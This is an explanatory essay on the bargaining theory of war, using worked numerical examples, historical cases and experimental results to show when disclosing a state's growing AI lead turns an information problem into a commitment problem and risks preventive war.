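# How revealing a growing AI lead can turn an information problem into a commitment problem

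## Why states fight when both would gain from a deal

In international relations, the bargaining theory of war explains war as a failed negotiation. Fighting destroys lives, money and territory, so both sides would do better to agree in advance on roughly what the war would have given them. Over the past thirty years this view has displaced an older one, in which states fight because they want something and expect to win it. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) reports that the bargaining theory now dominates the field's widely used textbooks. Writers on artificial intelligence have taken up the theory because a country that pulls ahead in AI may gain power over its rivals, who may prefer to fight before that happens. Whether showing rivals the facts about that lead helps prevent war depends on why negotiations fail.

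Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave the puzzle its usual form by asking why states fight when both sides know beforehand that war will bring losses, and both would prefer to reach the same settlement without them. Historians often explain a war by showing that its leaders thought the gains worth the losses, but this does not explain why the two sides failed to agree on that settlement in advance. The stock answer in Fearon's field was anarchy, the lack of a world government to punish the use of force. He thought this incomplete, since the freedom to fight does not explain why a state would choose such a destructive way of dividing things up.

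### The bargaining range

A state's war value is what it expects to get from fighting, after the costs. If two states dispute a prize worth 1, such as territory or influence, and the winner of a war takes all of it, a state that wins with probability p at a cost of c has a war value of p − c. Suppose one of them, the leading state, is growing in relative power, while the other, the lagging state, is declining. The leading state may still be the weaker one today. If the leading state would win with probability 0.4, the lagging state with probability 0.6, and war would cost each of them 0.1, their war values are 0.3 and 0.5. These add up to 0.8 rather than 1 because the war would destroy 0.2.

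Any split that gives the leading state between 0.3 and 0.5 leaves the lagging state with 0.5 to 0.7, and neither can then gain by fighting. These divisions form the bargaining range, whose width equals the joint cost of war, whichever state is stronger. If the leading state's chance of winning rose to 0.6, the range would move up to between 0.5 and 0.7 and stay just as wide. A change in relative strength therefore affects how much each state gets from a deal, but does not by itself affect whether a deal exists.

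The result rests on three assumptions that Fearon considered mild: there is one true chance of victory, even if the states estimate it differently; leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake; and the states can divide the prize finely enough to reach a deal both prefer to war. The last assumption looks the weakest because some prizes, such as a throne or a holy city, seem indivisible, but Fearon pointed out that states can compensate with money or concessions on other issues. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that even if a prize is indivisible, two states could both prefer drawing lots for it to fighting, and that the difficulty is that the loser might not honour the draw.

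That leaves, according to Fearon, essentially two mechanisms. In an information problem, a state knows something about its strength or resolve that its rival does not, and may gain by misrepresenting it. In a commitment problem, a deal better than war exists, but one side will later have reason to break it and nothing can hold that side to it. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in fighting is much like explaining why a coin came up heads.

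### Private information and the reasons to misrepresent it

A disagreement about strength can wipe out the bargaining range. In Fearon's illustration, two players divide $100, and either can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum. At even odds, fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. If each feels sure of winning, each will insist on at least $80, and no split can satisfy both. But rational players should notice that they cannot both be right, and that they would gain by sharing what they know. Fearon therefore thinks ignorance alone explains little, and asks why states do not simply tell each other the truth.

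Suppose that, in the earlier example, the lagging state instead makes a single offer, which the leading state can accept or answer with war. The lagging state does not know how strong its rival is. With probability 0.7 the leading state is weak, and war is worth 0.3 to it and 0.5 to the lagging state, as before. With probability 0.3 the leading state is strong, and war is worth 0.5 to it and 0.3 to the lagging state. Only two offers are worth considering, the least a weak rival would accept and the least a strong one would.

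| Offer to the leading state | If it is weak (probability 0.7) | If it is strong (probability 0.3) | Lagging state's expected share | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Accepts; lagging state keeps 0.7 | Fights; lagging state gets 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | Accepts; lagging state keeps 0.5 | Accepts; lagging state keeps 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

The lagging state does best with the low offer, so war comes with probability 0.3. It knowingly takes this risk because the low offer lets it keep an extra 0.2 if its rival is weak and loses it 0.2 through war if its rival is strong, and the rival is more likely to be weak. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, call this a risk-reward trade-off, and it recurs throughout the literature. With these numbers, the lagging state would offer 0.5 and avoid war if it thought its rival was more likely to be strong than weak.

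Suppose instead that the leading state could prove whether it is weak or strong. The lagging state would offer 0.3 to a weak rival and 0.5 to a strong one, and war would never happen. The lagging state's expected share would rise from 0.58 to 0.64. This gain of 0.06 comes from avoiding a 0.3 chance of a war that destroys 0.2. The lagging state gets all of it because it makes the offers. The leading state gets 0.3 if weak and 0.5 if strong, with or without disclosure, so in this set-up it gains nothing by disclosing, and even a small disadvantage to doing so would deter it.

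It is also hard for a state to prove its strength. A weak leading state would like its rival to think it strong, since that would bring it 0.5 instead of 0.3, and the lagging state knows this. Fearon let one state make an announcement that did not itself change either state's payoffs before the other made its demand. He showed that, except in cases where the demand is random, the announcement changes neither the demand nor the risk of war. In his example, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador on 21 July 1914 that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state, Jagow, had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." A signal is convincing only if sending it involves a loss or risk that a bluffer would not accept. Mobilising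 troops can meet that test, but it does so by creating a real danger of war.

States also have reasons to hide strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could not have convinced the Russians by saying so, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. Lindsey (2018) makes the general argument in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that an uninformed opponent may choose the wrong strategy, and that a state can gain more on the battlefield from that mistake than it would gain in negotiations by disclosing its capabilities. On this account, both strong and weak states may prefer to hide their capabilities.

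Whether a better negotiating procedure can replace disclosure depends on what states are hiding. If they know who would probably win and are unsure only how much the other minds the losses of war, a mediator can propose shares in proportion to military strength, and everyone will prefer them to war. But Fey and Ramsay (2011) showed in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* that if states are unsure about strength itself and the losses from war would be small enough, no procedure that leaves them free to walk away can guarantee peace.

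The worked case is on the safe side of that line. If a mediator proposed an even split, a strong leading state would accept 0.5, and so would the lagging state, whose war value averages 0.44 across the two possibilities. If the cost of war were halved to 0.1, shared equally, a strong leading state would need 0.55 and the lagging state would expect 0.49 from fighting, which adds up to more than there is to divide. The mediator could not solve this by reserving a larger share for a strong leading state, because a weak one would claim it too. A secret about AI capability is largely a secret about strength, so it belongs to the harder kind, which strengthens the case for evidence that a bluffer cannot fake.

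Fearon's work gives some reason to doubt how much such evidence would achieve. He noted that if hidden strength often mattered, leaders facing a stubborn opponent should sometimes conclude that the opponent was stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear instance of this in any crisis, though leaders often revise their view of an opponent's resolve. He suspected that leaders' limited ability to forecast a war might explain more disagreements about strength than secrecy does. If he was right, two governments could look at the same test results for an AI system and still disagree about what those results mean in a war.

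### Deals that would not last

Two states may still fight even when both know who would win, what war would cost and what the other wants, and can see a division that both prefer to war. This can happen if one of them will later be able to demand more and cannot bind itself not to. The lagging state expects its rival to grow stronger and reopen the bargain. A promise of restraint is worth little, because no authority above the two states can enforce it. If the coming shift in power is large enough relative to the cost of war, the lagging state does better to fight while its chances are still good. Agreement about relative power does not prevent such a war and is part of its cause. Fearon added that the lagging state need not expect an attack, because what it fears is the peace it will have to accept later.

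This is preventive war. It differs from pre-emptive war, which a state begins because it expects an attack soon and wants to strike first. Baliga and Sjöström note that pre-emption requires a first-strike advantage, meaning some military benefit from attacking instead of defending. Fearon compared it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but cannot promise not to shoot each other in the back. A state can have a motive for preventive war without that advantage, as long as it expects to be worse off in the future than it is now. Measures that calm fears of a surprise attack, such as pulling forces back from a border, therefore do not reduce the preventive motive.

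Writers on AI do not always distinguish preemptive from preventive war. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, OscarD (2025) warns of "pre-emptive war" in the period before one state builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If the aim is to stop a rival from building it, the war would usually be called preventive.

Fearon described another commitment problem, in which the concession itself shifts power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, largely because its leaders believed Stalin would use the advantage to press for more. Powell argued that all three commitment problems share a mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power.

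Information and commitment problems can also occur in the same crisis. In 1914, the German leaders who discounted Russia's warnings also feared its growing strength. Fearon doubted that this fear caused the war by itself, but thought it made them much more willing to risk one.

### What an AI lead reveals

An AI lead is an advantage in AI capability that could become military, economic or political power over a rival. An advantage that can't be converted into such power, such as a better chatbot, doesn't threaten a rival's sovereignty. One way a lead might become military power is by undermining nuclear deterrence. Since the late 1950s, the great powers have deterred one another with nuclear arsenals that could survive a first strike and retaliate. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large AI lead could let one side disarm the other without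 suffering that retaliation.

The most extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, enough power for one state to impose its preferred outcomes on all others and keep doing so. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this case as a game. The lagging state observes a signal from the leading state and decides whether to start a preventive conflict. If it doesn't, the leading state gains the advantage and can use it as it likes. Only the leading state knows whether it would then violate its rival's sovereignty. It therefore has to prove that it would show restraint, rather than that it is willing to fight, as in the usual signalling problem. The lagging state could know everything about the technology and still not know whether the leading state would restrain itself.

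Suppose the leading state lets outside inspectors test its best AI system. The results help show what the leading state could win by fighting today, which the lagging state in the worked case needed to know before choosing between 0.3 and 0.5. Compared with last year's results, they also give some idea of how fast and how far the leading state's AI-based power will grow. It is hard to disclose current strength without also disclosing future growth, because much of what makes an AI programme strong now (chips, data centres, skilled researchers, good algorithms) will also make it stronger next year. If the tests show that the leading state's war value is 0.3, a deal is possible today. But if the same evidence points to a much higher value in two years, the lagging state learns that the 0.7 it keeps under that deal may not last.

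The worked case cannot show this danger because it leaves out the future. Once the secret is out, the lagging state always prefers conceding to fighting, however much it has to concede, because it keeps what the war would have destroyed. Powell objected that models built this way give a strange reading of the 1930s. In his account, Britain went to war because it had become more confident, after Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy, not because it was unsure what would satisfy him and offered too little. Powell wrote that when states face adversaries of this kind, war comes to look more likely as they learn more. A leading state that credibly reveals a growing AI lead could therefore teach its rival enough about the present to make a deal, or enough about the future to fight.

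## How a known shift in power leads to preventive war

To study wars that better information would not prevent, theorists use games of complete information, in which each side knows what the other wants, what losses war would bring, and how fast power is shifting. Powell defended this simplification as a way to isolate the causes of war that would remain even if both sides knew all this.

### A two-period example

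The two states from the earlier example now divide a prize worth 1 twice, once today and once in the next period. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, so they value a share of the next prize at 0.9 times the same share today. Their war values today are again 0.3 for the leading state and 0.5 for the other. Both states know that by the next period, the leading state's chance of winning a war will rise from 0.4 to 0.9 and its war value from 0.3 to 0.8.

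The example assumes that a strike today stops the shift, so the leading state's war value stays at 0.3. It also assumes that the states settle peacefully in the second period, with the leading state taking exactly its war value and the lagging state keeping the rest.

| What happens today | Leading state's war value next period | Lagging state gets today | Lagging state gets next period | Total for the lagging state |
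|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging state strikes | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.13 |
| Peace; leading state takes 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.88 |
| Peace; leading state gives up the whole prize | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.18 |
| Peace; leading state gives up the whole prize | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.09 |

If the leading state must have 0.3 today, the lagging state gets 0.88 from peace and 1.13 from striking, so it strikes. It does so even though neither state has misjudged anything and a division of 0.3 and 0.7 was a good deal when only today mattered. The war destroys 0.2 and leaves the leading state with 0.57 over the two periods, instead of the 1.02 it would have had from peace.

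The lagging state gains by striking because a strike stops the shift in power. If the leading state grew just as fast after being attacked, striking would be worth only 0.68 and the lagging state would keep the peace. A less patient lagging state, one that valued the next prize at less than 0.4 of today's, would accept the 0.88 deal's terms because it would care too little about the future loss.

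The leading state can promise moderation, but the lagging state has no reason to believe it. Suppose the leading state takes 0.3 today and promises to take only 0.5 next period, leaving the other 0.5 to its rival. If it kept that promise, the lagging state would get 1.15 in total, which is better than striking, and the leading state would get 0.75, which is better than being struck. But when the next period comes, the leading state can get 0.8 by fighting, so it has no reason to settle for 0.5. The lagging state can foresee this today. According to Powell, the most that a leading state can credibly promise for later is what remains after subtracting what it could then win in a war. Here that is 0.2, and promising more gives the lagging state no further reason to keep the peace. This holds even if the government means its promise, because it may still be tempted to break it later.

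### Powell's condition

Powell generalised this reasoning into a test for when war must occur. Let M₁(t) be the total that the leading state can secure, over the present and the future, by fighting at time t, and let M₂(t) be the same for the lagging state. B is the value of everything there is to divide, now and later, and δ is the discount factor. To avoid war, the leading state can offer all of today's prize plus the part of the future that it can credibly leave to its rival. If this comes to less than M₂(t), the lagging state fights. Rearranging the terms gives:

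δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side is how much the leading state's power grows in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two states save by not fighting. War follows when the shift exceeds the surplus. In the example, the surplus is 1.90 − (0.57 + 1.13), or 0.20. If the leading state's war value rises to 0.8, the shift is 0.72 − 0.57, or 0.15, so peace is possible. If it rises to 0.9, the shift is 0.24, so peace is not possible.

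This condition is sufficient for war, but it is hard to meet because it assumes the most generous deal the leading state could make. Even when it isn't met, the states may fight if something rules out that deal, as happened in the example when the leading state insisted on its 0.3.

The effects of a power shift's size, its speed and the destructiveness of war are easiest to separate in a special case that Powell derived from Fearon's model of preventive war. The states are very patient, war destroys a fraction d of all present and future benefits, and the leading state's chance of victory rises by Δ. War is then certain if Δ(1 − d) > d. If war would destroy a tenth of the benefits, this condition requires the chance of victory to rise by more than about 0.11. If war would destroy a fifth, the rise has to be more than 0.25. If war would destroy half, the rise would have to be more than 1,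 which is impossible.

The speed of a shift in power matters because the condition compares the surplus with the change from one round of bargaining to the next. If d is 0.2, a rise of 0.5 in a single step guarantees war, but the same rise spread evenly over three rounds does not, because each step is only about 0.17. The states can adjust their bargain between steps. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) describes a slowly declining state as exposed to salami tactics, in which its rival extracts a series of small concessions, none of them worth a war.

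The same logic applies to concessions that themselves shift power, such as the islands Finland refused to cede in 1939. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which a state keeps conceding rather than fighting, as long as each small concession shifts power only a little. The rival always demands just enough to leave the state indifferent between yielding and fighting, so war never comes. A sudden jump in power can cause war, as when the next strip of land contains the only mountain pass. When Powell assumed that war destroys a fixed share of the benefits, the jump had to be fairly large to guarantee fighting.

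This reasoning applies to shifts in power that the lagging state cannot prevent with threats, such as those that might come from faster economic growth. But a threat can deter in advance a shift that would come from fully visible arming, as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains.

### Concessions made in advance

Since the leading state can't credibly promise future concessions, it has to make them now if it wants peace. In the example, its war value is due to rise to 0.8, so it must leave its rival at least 0.95 of today's prize. It is better off doing so, because keeping 0.05 today and taking 0.8 next period gives it a discounted total of 0.77, against 0.57 if the lagging state attacked.

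This stops working when the leading state would have to hand over more than exists today. If its war value will rise to 0.9, handing over the whole prize gives the lagging state 1.09, and striking gives it 1.13. The leading state would give up the missing 0.04 from its future gains, but it can't transfer them yet. Powell's later survey, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, compares this to a shortage of ready money. The shortage is worse in hard times, when there is less to hand over, and it eases if the leading state can borrow or get help from a third party. But borrowing raises its own commitment problem, because the lender has to believe that a much stronger state will repay.

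Powell himself thought readmight doubt that power would shift so much that even full concession could not prevent war. One reason is that a state that sees itself falling behind can offset some of the change by moving spending from civilian uses to arms. The example supports his doubt, because a war value of 0.9 means that the leading state goes from likely loser to certain winner in one period. Even the break-even point, a war value of about 0.86, corresponds to a 96 per cent chance of victory. Ordinary economic growth rarely shifts power that much between one negotiation and the next. A decisive strategic advantage would do so by definition, so the condition matters more for extreme forecasts about AI than for modest ones.

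The result also depends on how long the damage from war lasts. The example subtracts the damage only once, from the first prize. If war destroyed as much of the second prize as of the first, striking would be worth 0.95 to the lagging state instead of 1.13. It would still prefer striking to a deal worth 0.88, but offering it the whole prize today would now be enough to prevent war, even if the leading state were certain to win later.

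The cost of deterring a rival can itself give a state a reason to fight. Powell pointed out that most models treat war as costly and deterrence as free. If a state has to spend heavily every year to keep a growing rival in check, one war that removes the rival may look cheaper. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the Soviet Union's future nuclear force. He seems to have thought the United States could deter the Soviets, but he worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely would "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether duty to future generations might require choosing the best moment to start a war. The United States never started one, so the letter shows only that a government took this reasoning seriously.

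A leading state could also make victory less valuable. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen 2021) models a rising economic power that can either remove trade barriers, enlarging the market it divides with a declining power, or leave them up. Both states have complete information. If the declining power's war costs are high enough, the rising power removes the barriers and peace holds. If those costs are lower, removing the barriers makes the market worth seizing while the declining power still has the advantage, so the rising power may do better to keep the market small. Liu and Wen apply this to China, treating its entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 as the removal of a barrier that had discouraged a trade war. One case chosen to fit a model is weak evidence, but the mechanism does not depend on either state's promises.

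### How fighting could solve the problem

Leventoğlu and Slantchev challenged this line of explanation by asking how fighting resolves a state's inability to commit itself. They require a theory of war to be complete, so that it explains both how wars begin and how they end, and coherent, so that the ending removes the original cause. The information account meets both requirements because battles reveal who is stronger, the two sides' expectations converge, and they settle. The commitment account in its usual form does not, because its models treat war as a single lottery that one side wins outright.

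Most real wars end before either side wins a total military victory. By Leventoğlu and Slantchev's count, 67 of the 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 ended with both sides still able to fight. If the commitment problem remained when they settled, then peace was possible despite it, and it can't have caused the war. Gartzke had concluded that any rationalist explanation of war needs some missing information, but Leventoğlu and Slantchev set out to show that it doesn't.

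In their model, two players with full information each hold a stock of resources and dispute a further prize. In every period they bargain and then choose whether to fight. Both players lose resources in a battle, and one may collapse, in which case the other takes everything that remains. A player who attacks when the other does not runs no risk of collapse in that battle. This advantage of surprise acts as the power shift, because a player who decides not to attack gives the advantage to its opponent.

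In this model, destruction eventually makes peace possible. The chance of winning by surprise never changes, but each battle shrinks the amount to be won, which reduces the temptation to attack. Once the threat of a few more battles is enough to deter a surprise attack, the players can settle. They could settle sooner if each could credibly threaten to fight to the end. But their wish for peace prolongs the war, because neither believes such a threat when both know they would take the next chance to make peace.

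The working paper behind the article, Leventoğlu and Slantchev's *The Armed Peace* (2006), gives a numerical example. Two players start with 30 units each and fight over a prize worth 12. Each player loses 1 unit per battle, and every battle carries an 18 per cent chance that somebody collapses. If neither has collapsed after twelve battles, they make peace. By then the total, including the prize, has fallen from 72 units to 48. An equal split leaves each player with 24, less than the 30 each would have had by conceding the prize at the start.

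This example is meant as an illustration, and it has a weakness as an account of negotiated peace. With an 18 per cent chance of collapse in every battle, the probability that both players survive twelve battles is about 9 per cent. In the other 91 per cent of cases, the war ends with one side's collapse, the outcome the example was meant to do without. The answer also fits a surprise attack better than steady growth. Using up resources reduces what an attacker can gain, but it doesn't by itself stop one country from growing faster than another once the fighting ends. The explanation of preventive war therefore still depends on the assumption that a strike stops the shift. A lagging state has to destroy the sources of its rival's growth or keep suppressing them, and if it can do neither, the war doesn't solve the commitment problem.

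### Testing the logic in a laboratory

Historical cases rarely show whether leaders would have acted differently if the shift in power had been slightly smaller. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested this with students in sessions at Nanjing Audit University in China.

The computer paired a rising player with a declining one for two stages, each with 10 tokens to divide. In each stage the rising player made an offer, and the declining player accepted it or fought. Only the declining player could start a fight, so that player had no reason to fear an attack. A fight cancelled all offers and ended the round. The winner received 20 tokens, and fighting cost each player 5. The declining player's chance of winning was 80 per cent in the first stage and 30 per cent in the second, and everybody knew these numbers.

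Fighting at once was therefore worth 11 tokens on average to the declining player (80 per cent of 20, minus 5). The rising player could offer at most 10 in the first stage and had no reason to offer anything in the second, so the theory predicts war every time. In a second version, the declining player's initial chance of winning was 70 per cent, so fighting was worth only 9 and the rising player could offer enough to avoid war. In a third, the rising player could commit in advance to its second-stage offer. Four other versions changed other conditions.

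| Version | Prediction | Declining players who attacked in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 80% chance falling to 30%, fighting costs 5 | War | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift: 70% falling to 30% | Peace | 41.0% |
| Binding second-stage offer | Peace | 44.3% |
| Two minutes of free messages before each round | War | 28.9% |
| Same partner for all 20 rounds | War | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs 9 | Peace | 26.8% |
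| Fighting costs 1 | War | 71.8% |

Size, cost and commitment all changed the attack rate in the direction the theory predicts. The players also behaved much as the theory describes. In the baseline, the most common first-stage offer was the full 10 tokens, and rising players who reached the second stage offered less than half a token on average. Rising players could announce their second-stage plans beforehand, but the announcements had no measurable effect on whether declining players attacked.

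The theory was much worse at predicting the level of conflict. It predicted certain war in the baseline and certain peace with the smaller shift, but the observed rates of conflict differed by less than 16 percentage points. Some declining players may have preferred a safe 10 tokens to a gamble worth 11 on average, or regarded half of the 20 tokens as fair. In the version with costly fighting, by contrast, attacks fell close to zero in later rounds, once rising players had learned to offer everything at the start.

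Binding offers reduced the attack rate by about 12 percentage points, less than one might hope for from a direct remedy for the commitment problem. Part of the reason is that in 42 per cent of cases, rising players committed themselves to less than the 11 tokens that fighting was worth. Declining players attacked in about 60 per cent of those cases, compared with 32 per cent when the total was 11 or more. Rising players overall earned no more than in the baseline, while declining players earned 11.8 tokens instead of 10.2. Free conversation worked better, apparently because it helped pairs settle on one of two even splits, 10 and 0 or 5 and 5.

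The participants were students who took home about ten dollars, so how often they attacked is weak evidence of how often governments would. Comparisons between versions of the experiment are more informative, and they suggest that the shift and the cost of war influence people who understand both. A limitation is that declining players could only accept or fight. *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War* (Dong and Huang, 2026), a plan registered in March 2026, describes a follow-up in which these players can also use sanctions to slow the shift.

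## When learning a rival's trajectory prevents war and when it causes one

In both Powell's condition and the Nanjing experiment, the two sides know how much power will shift. A government watching a rival's AI programme has to guess. It may be sure that the rival is gaining and that no threat would stop it, without knowing whether the result will be a slight advantage or an overwhelming one. Evidence about the rival's trajectory, meaning how fast and how far its AI-based power will grow, can make war more or less likely, depending on what the government believed before it saw the evidence.

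### The belief that tips a state into war

A variant of the two-period example, again with invented numbers, shows how this works. As before, the leading state's war value today is 0.3, and it takes 0.3 of today's prize and leaves the lagging state 0.7. But now the leading state may grow fast or slowly. Fast growth would raise its war value to 0.8 by the next period, and slow growth only to 0.35. The leading state knows which will happen, while the lagging state can only estimate the probability of each.

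The lagging state loses whatever the leading state gains next period. Fast growth would take 0.5 of the next prize from it, which is worth 0.45 today at a discount factor of 0.9. Slow growth would take 0.05, worth 0.045 today. A strike would prevent either loss, but the lagging state would give up 0.2 today, because it gets 0.5 from fighting and 0.7 from the deal. It would therefore attack if it knew its rival was growing fast, but not if it knew the growth was slow.

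When it does not know, it weighs the 0.2 against the loss it expects on average. If q is the probability it gives to fast growth, it strikes when:

0.45q + 0.045(1 − q) > 0.2

This holds when q is above about 0.38. Now suppose that the lagging state learns the truth before it decides, and that its earlier belief was a fair estimate of the odds.

| Lagging state's belief that growth is fast | Chance of war if the trajectory stays secret | Chance of war if the lagging state learns it |
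|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

A lagging state that initially puts the probability of fast growth by its rival at 0.25 would keep the peace without disclosure. Disclosure gives it a reason to fight in the one case in four where growth is fast. If its initial estimate were 0.6, it would attack unless disclosure showed that the rival was growing slowly.

The effect is largest near the threshold. Just below it, disclosure raises the chance of war from 0 to about 0.38, and just above it, disclosure lowers the chance from 1 to about 0.38. The same briefing could make war more likely for one government and less likely for another, even if both started with almost the same opinion of the rival's AI programme.

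The threshold also depends on what the lagging state would lose by fighting. If that loss were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the lagging state would strike whenever it put the probability that its rival is growing fast above about 0.14. The threshold would be about 0.63 for a loss of 0.3 and about 0.88 for a loss of 0.4. Disclosure changes nothing if the loss exceeds 0.45, because the lagging state will not attack even a rival it knows to be growing fast, or if the loss is below 0.045, because it will attack even a slow-growing rival.

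In both rows of the table, the lagging state is better off knowing the truth. At a belief of 0.25, learning it raises the lagging state's expected total over the two periods from about 1.18 to 1.25, even though it creates a risk of war. The leading state's expected total falls from about 0.72 to 0.60. At a belief of 0.6, both states gain. So a lagging state's demand for transparency is not evidence that transparency would make war less likely.

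These results assume that today's terms are fixed. If the states could renegotiate, disclosure might lead to a bigger concession today instead of a war, unless the leading state was about to grow so strong that even conceding all of today's prize would not be enough to prevent war. The danger at low beliefs is therefore greatest when terms are slow to change or growth is extreme.

Debs (2024) points out in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* that Powell's condition also implies that a given rise in power is more likely to lead to war if the leading state is weak today, because fighting now is more attractive to the lagging state. Suppose the leading state's war value will rise by 0.45. If it starts at 0.3, giving the lagging state all of today's prize leaves it only about 0.10 better off than striking would. If the leading state starts at 0.5, the margin is about 0.30. Evidence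 that a leading state is still weak but improving quickly may therefore be more dangerous than evidence of the same improvement in one that is already strong.

### Which states would choose to disclose

When the lagging state believes there is a 0.25 probability that the leading state is growing fast, a fast-growing leader gets a payoff of 1.02 over the two periods if it keeps its growth secret and 0.57 if the lagging state finds out and strikes. A slow-growing leader gets about 0.62 either way, so it has no reason to go to any trouble to prove that its growth is slow. When that probability is 0.6, the lagging state is about to strike, and a slow-growing leader can prevent the attack by proving that its growth is slow. A fast-growing leader can't offer that proof, so the lagging state infers from its silence that it is growing fast.

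In this example, a leading state discloses voluntarily only when doing so lowers the chance of war. The disclosures that raise that chance are ones it did not choose at the time, such as a spy's report, a leak, or a report it had committed to make before it knew how fast it would grow.

Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, reach a similar conclusion about a state trying to acquire a weapon its rival already has. If the rival cannot check what the state tells it, the state will always claim that its progress is slow, and the rival will ignore the claim. If the state can open its programme to full inspection, it may need to prove that its progress is slow to prevent an attack. If its progress is fast, it should reveal this late or not at all.

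### Evidence that is only partly reliable

Nobody can observe a trajectory directly. A test result or a count of chips may suggest fast growth when growth is slow. Suppose a warning sign appears in 80 per cent of cases where growth is fast and in 20 per cent of cases where it is slow. A lagging state that initially puts the probability of fast growth at 0.25 should raise it to about 0.57 on seeing the sign, which is enough to make it strike. The chance that it sees the sign and goes to war is 0.35, compared with 0.25 if it could learn the truth and 0 if it learned nothing. That 0.35 consists of a 0.20 chance of war with a fast-growing rival and a 0.15 chance of war with a slow-growing one.

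The same sign helps more when the lagging state starts with a 0.6 belief that its rival is growing fast. If the sign does not appear, that belief falls to about 0.27 and the state holds back. The chance of war drops from 1 to 0.56, slightly below the 0.6 it would be if the state knew its rival's growth for certain, because some fast-growing rivals go undetected.

A government can also read too much into weak evidence. In *Are You Certain?*, Schub argues that certainty about an opponent's military makes war less likely when it is justified by the available information, but that leaders and advisers often overestimate how precise their knowledge is. Schub expects this error to be most common when the officials in charge of diplomacy don't help make the estimates, or when leaders have no combat experience.

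The threshold example shows how much such an error can matter. Suppose the warning sign is weak, appearing in 60 per cent of fast cases and 40 per cent of slow ones. Seeing it should raise a government's belief that the case is fast from 0.25 to only 0.33, which is below the threshold, so a careful government would not go to war. A government that mistook it for the more reliable sign would raise its belief to 0.57 and strike. Because the sign appears in 45 per cent of all cases, overconfidence alone would raise the chance of war from zero to 45 per cent.

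### When the same evidence reveals strength and growth

In the examples so far, the lagging state knows how strong its rival is today. But one set of AI test results may reveal both current strength and future growth, and a stronger state may also be growing faster. Suppose, as in the earlier bargaining example, that the leading state is weak with probability 0.7 and strong with probability 0.3. War is worth 0.3 to it today if it is weak and 0.5 if it is strong. By the next period, war will still be worth 0.3 to a weak leading state, but its value to a strong one will have grown to 0.95.

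The lagging state moves first. It can strike or make an offer, which the leading state either accepts or answers with war. By the second period, both states know whether the leading state is strong, and they settle on terms that give the leading state its war value.

The example also assumes that a strike by the lagging state stops the leading state's growth, because it targets the data centres or whatever else the growth depends on, while a war that the leading state starts after rejecting an offer does not. If that war also stopped the growth, a strong leading state would accept even a poor offer today to avoid losing it.

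| What the lagging state does today | Its total if the rival is weak (probability 0.7) | Its total if the rival is strong and growing (probability 0.3) | Its expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers 0.3 | 1.33 (rival accepts) | 0.345 (rival fights) | 1.03 |
| Offers 0.5 | 1.13 (rival accepts) | 0.545 (rival accepts) | 0.95 |
| Strikes | 1.13 | 0.75 | 1.02 |

If the leading state discloses nothing, the lagging state does best by making the low offer. A weak rival accepts it and a strong one fights, so war comes with probability 0.3. If disclosure tells the lagging state which rival it faces, it makes the low offer to a weak one, which accepts. Against a strong one, a deal gives it at most 0.545 and a strike gives it 0.75, so it strikes. War still comes with probability 0.3, but it is now a preventive war instead of one caused by a rejected offer.

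Disclosure can prevent war if a strong leading state's war value would instead stay at 0.5. Without knowing its rival's strength, the lagging state still gambles on the low offer, and war still comes with probability 0.3. Once it knows that its rival is strong, it gets 0.95 from offering 0.5 and only 0.75 from striking, so it makes the offer and there is no war. Disclosure prevents the war whenever a strong rival's future war value is below about 0.72, but above that it changes only how the war begins.

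That change gives a strong and growing leading state good reason to resist disclosure, even though disclosure does not change the chance of war. The state's payoff over the two periods is about 1.36 if it starts the war, because its growth continues, and 0.95 if its rival strikes first.

Evidence about a rival's strength alone would be better at preventing war than evidence about both its strength and its growth. If the lagging state learned that its rival was strong but thought there was less than about a one-half chance that the rival was also growing, it would offer 0.5 and keep the peace. With AI, however, evidence of strength is hard to separate from evidence of growth.

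Concessions could also prevent the strike, as Powell's condition implies. If a strong leading state could irrevocably give the lagging state about 0.71 of today's prize before the lagging state decided whether to strike, the lagging state would do at least as well by keeping the peace. This can't happen in the example because only the lagging state can make offers.

It also leaves out what economists call the ratchet effect. A state that accepts poor terms shows that it is weak, and its rival may demand more next time. Expecting this, the state might refuse terms it would otherwise accept. Debs finds that this does not convincingly explain war by itself, because the state can ask for more at the start to make up for harsher terms later. But secrets about AI mostly concern capabilities instead of resolve, and Debs notes that a model by Fearon and Jin gives less reassuring results for uncertainty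 about capabilities.

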